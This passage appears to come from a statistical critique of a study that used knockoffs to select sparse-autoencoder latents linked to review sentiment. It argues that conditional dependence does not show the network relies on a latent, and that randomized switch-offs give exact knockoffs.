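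Other evidence in the paper is also weak. The average W of the selected latents was 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest, but selecting the highest scores creates a gap even in pure noise. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores as signs of misleading latents, although irrelevant latents get negative scores about half the time by chance. The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% was measured on its training data.

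### What a rejected null hypothesis means

Knockoffs test the hypothesis that a feature is independent of the response given the other features in the analysis. In Enkhbayar's study, rejecting this hypothesis would mean that a latent carries information about the review's sentiment that the other 511 latents lack. The response is a human label, so rejection would not mean that the network uses the latent. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the selected latents may not be causally important and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

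Using the network's output as the response would be a better test, but it would still not be enough if the analysis included only some of the latents. Suppose the output depends on a unit V that the analyst left out, and a recorded latent equals V plus noise. That latent can depend on the output given every other recorded latent, even though changing it doesn't affect the output. If the analysis included everything that determines the output, conditional dependence would imply reliance, because an output that doesn't rely on a latent is a function of the other variables alone. A selection of 512 latents is far from complete, and even a full set leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

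Guo and colleagues list Enkhbayar's study among those that control selection errors without testing the effect of an intervention. In their own experiment, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to feature-importance tests to select latents, yet regressions still greatly overstated the effects of steering those latents.

Exact knockoffs are easy to make when the analyst sets the features at random. If independent coin flips decide which units to switch off, a second set of flips, which the analyst never applies to the network, meets both conditions exactly. For a fixed input, a switch that never changes the output is a true null, and the knockoff+ threshold controls the expected share of such switches among those selected. With a score that includes interactions, the same guarantee would also cover switches that matter only in combination.
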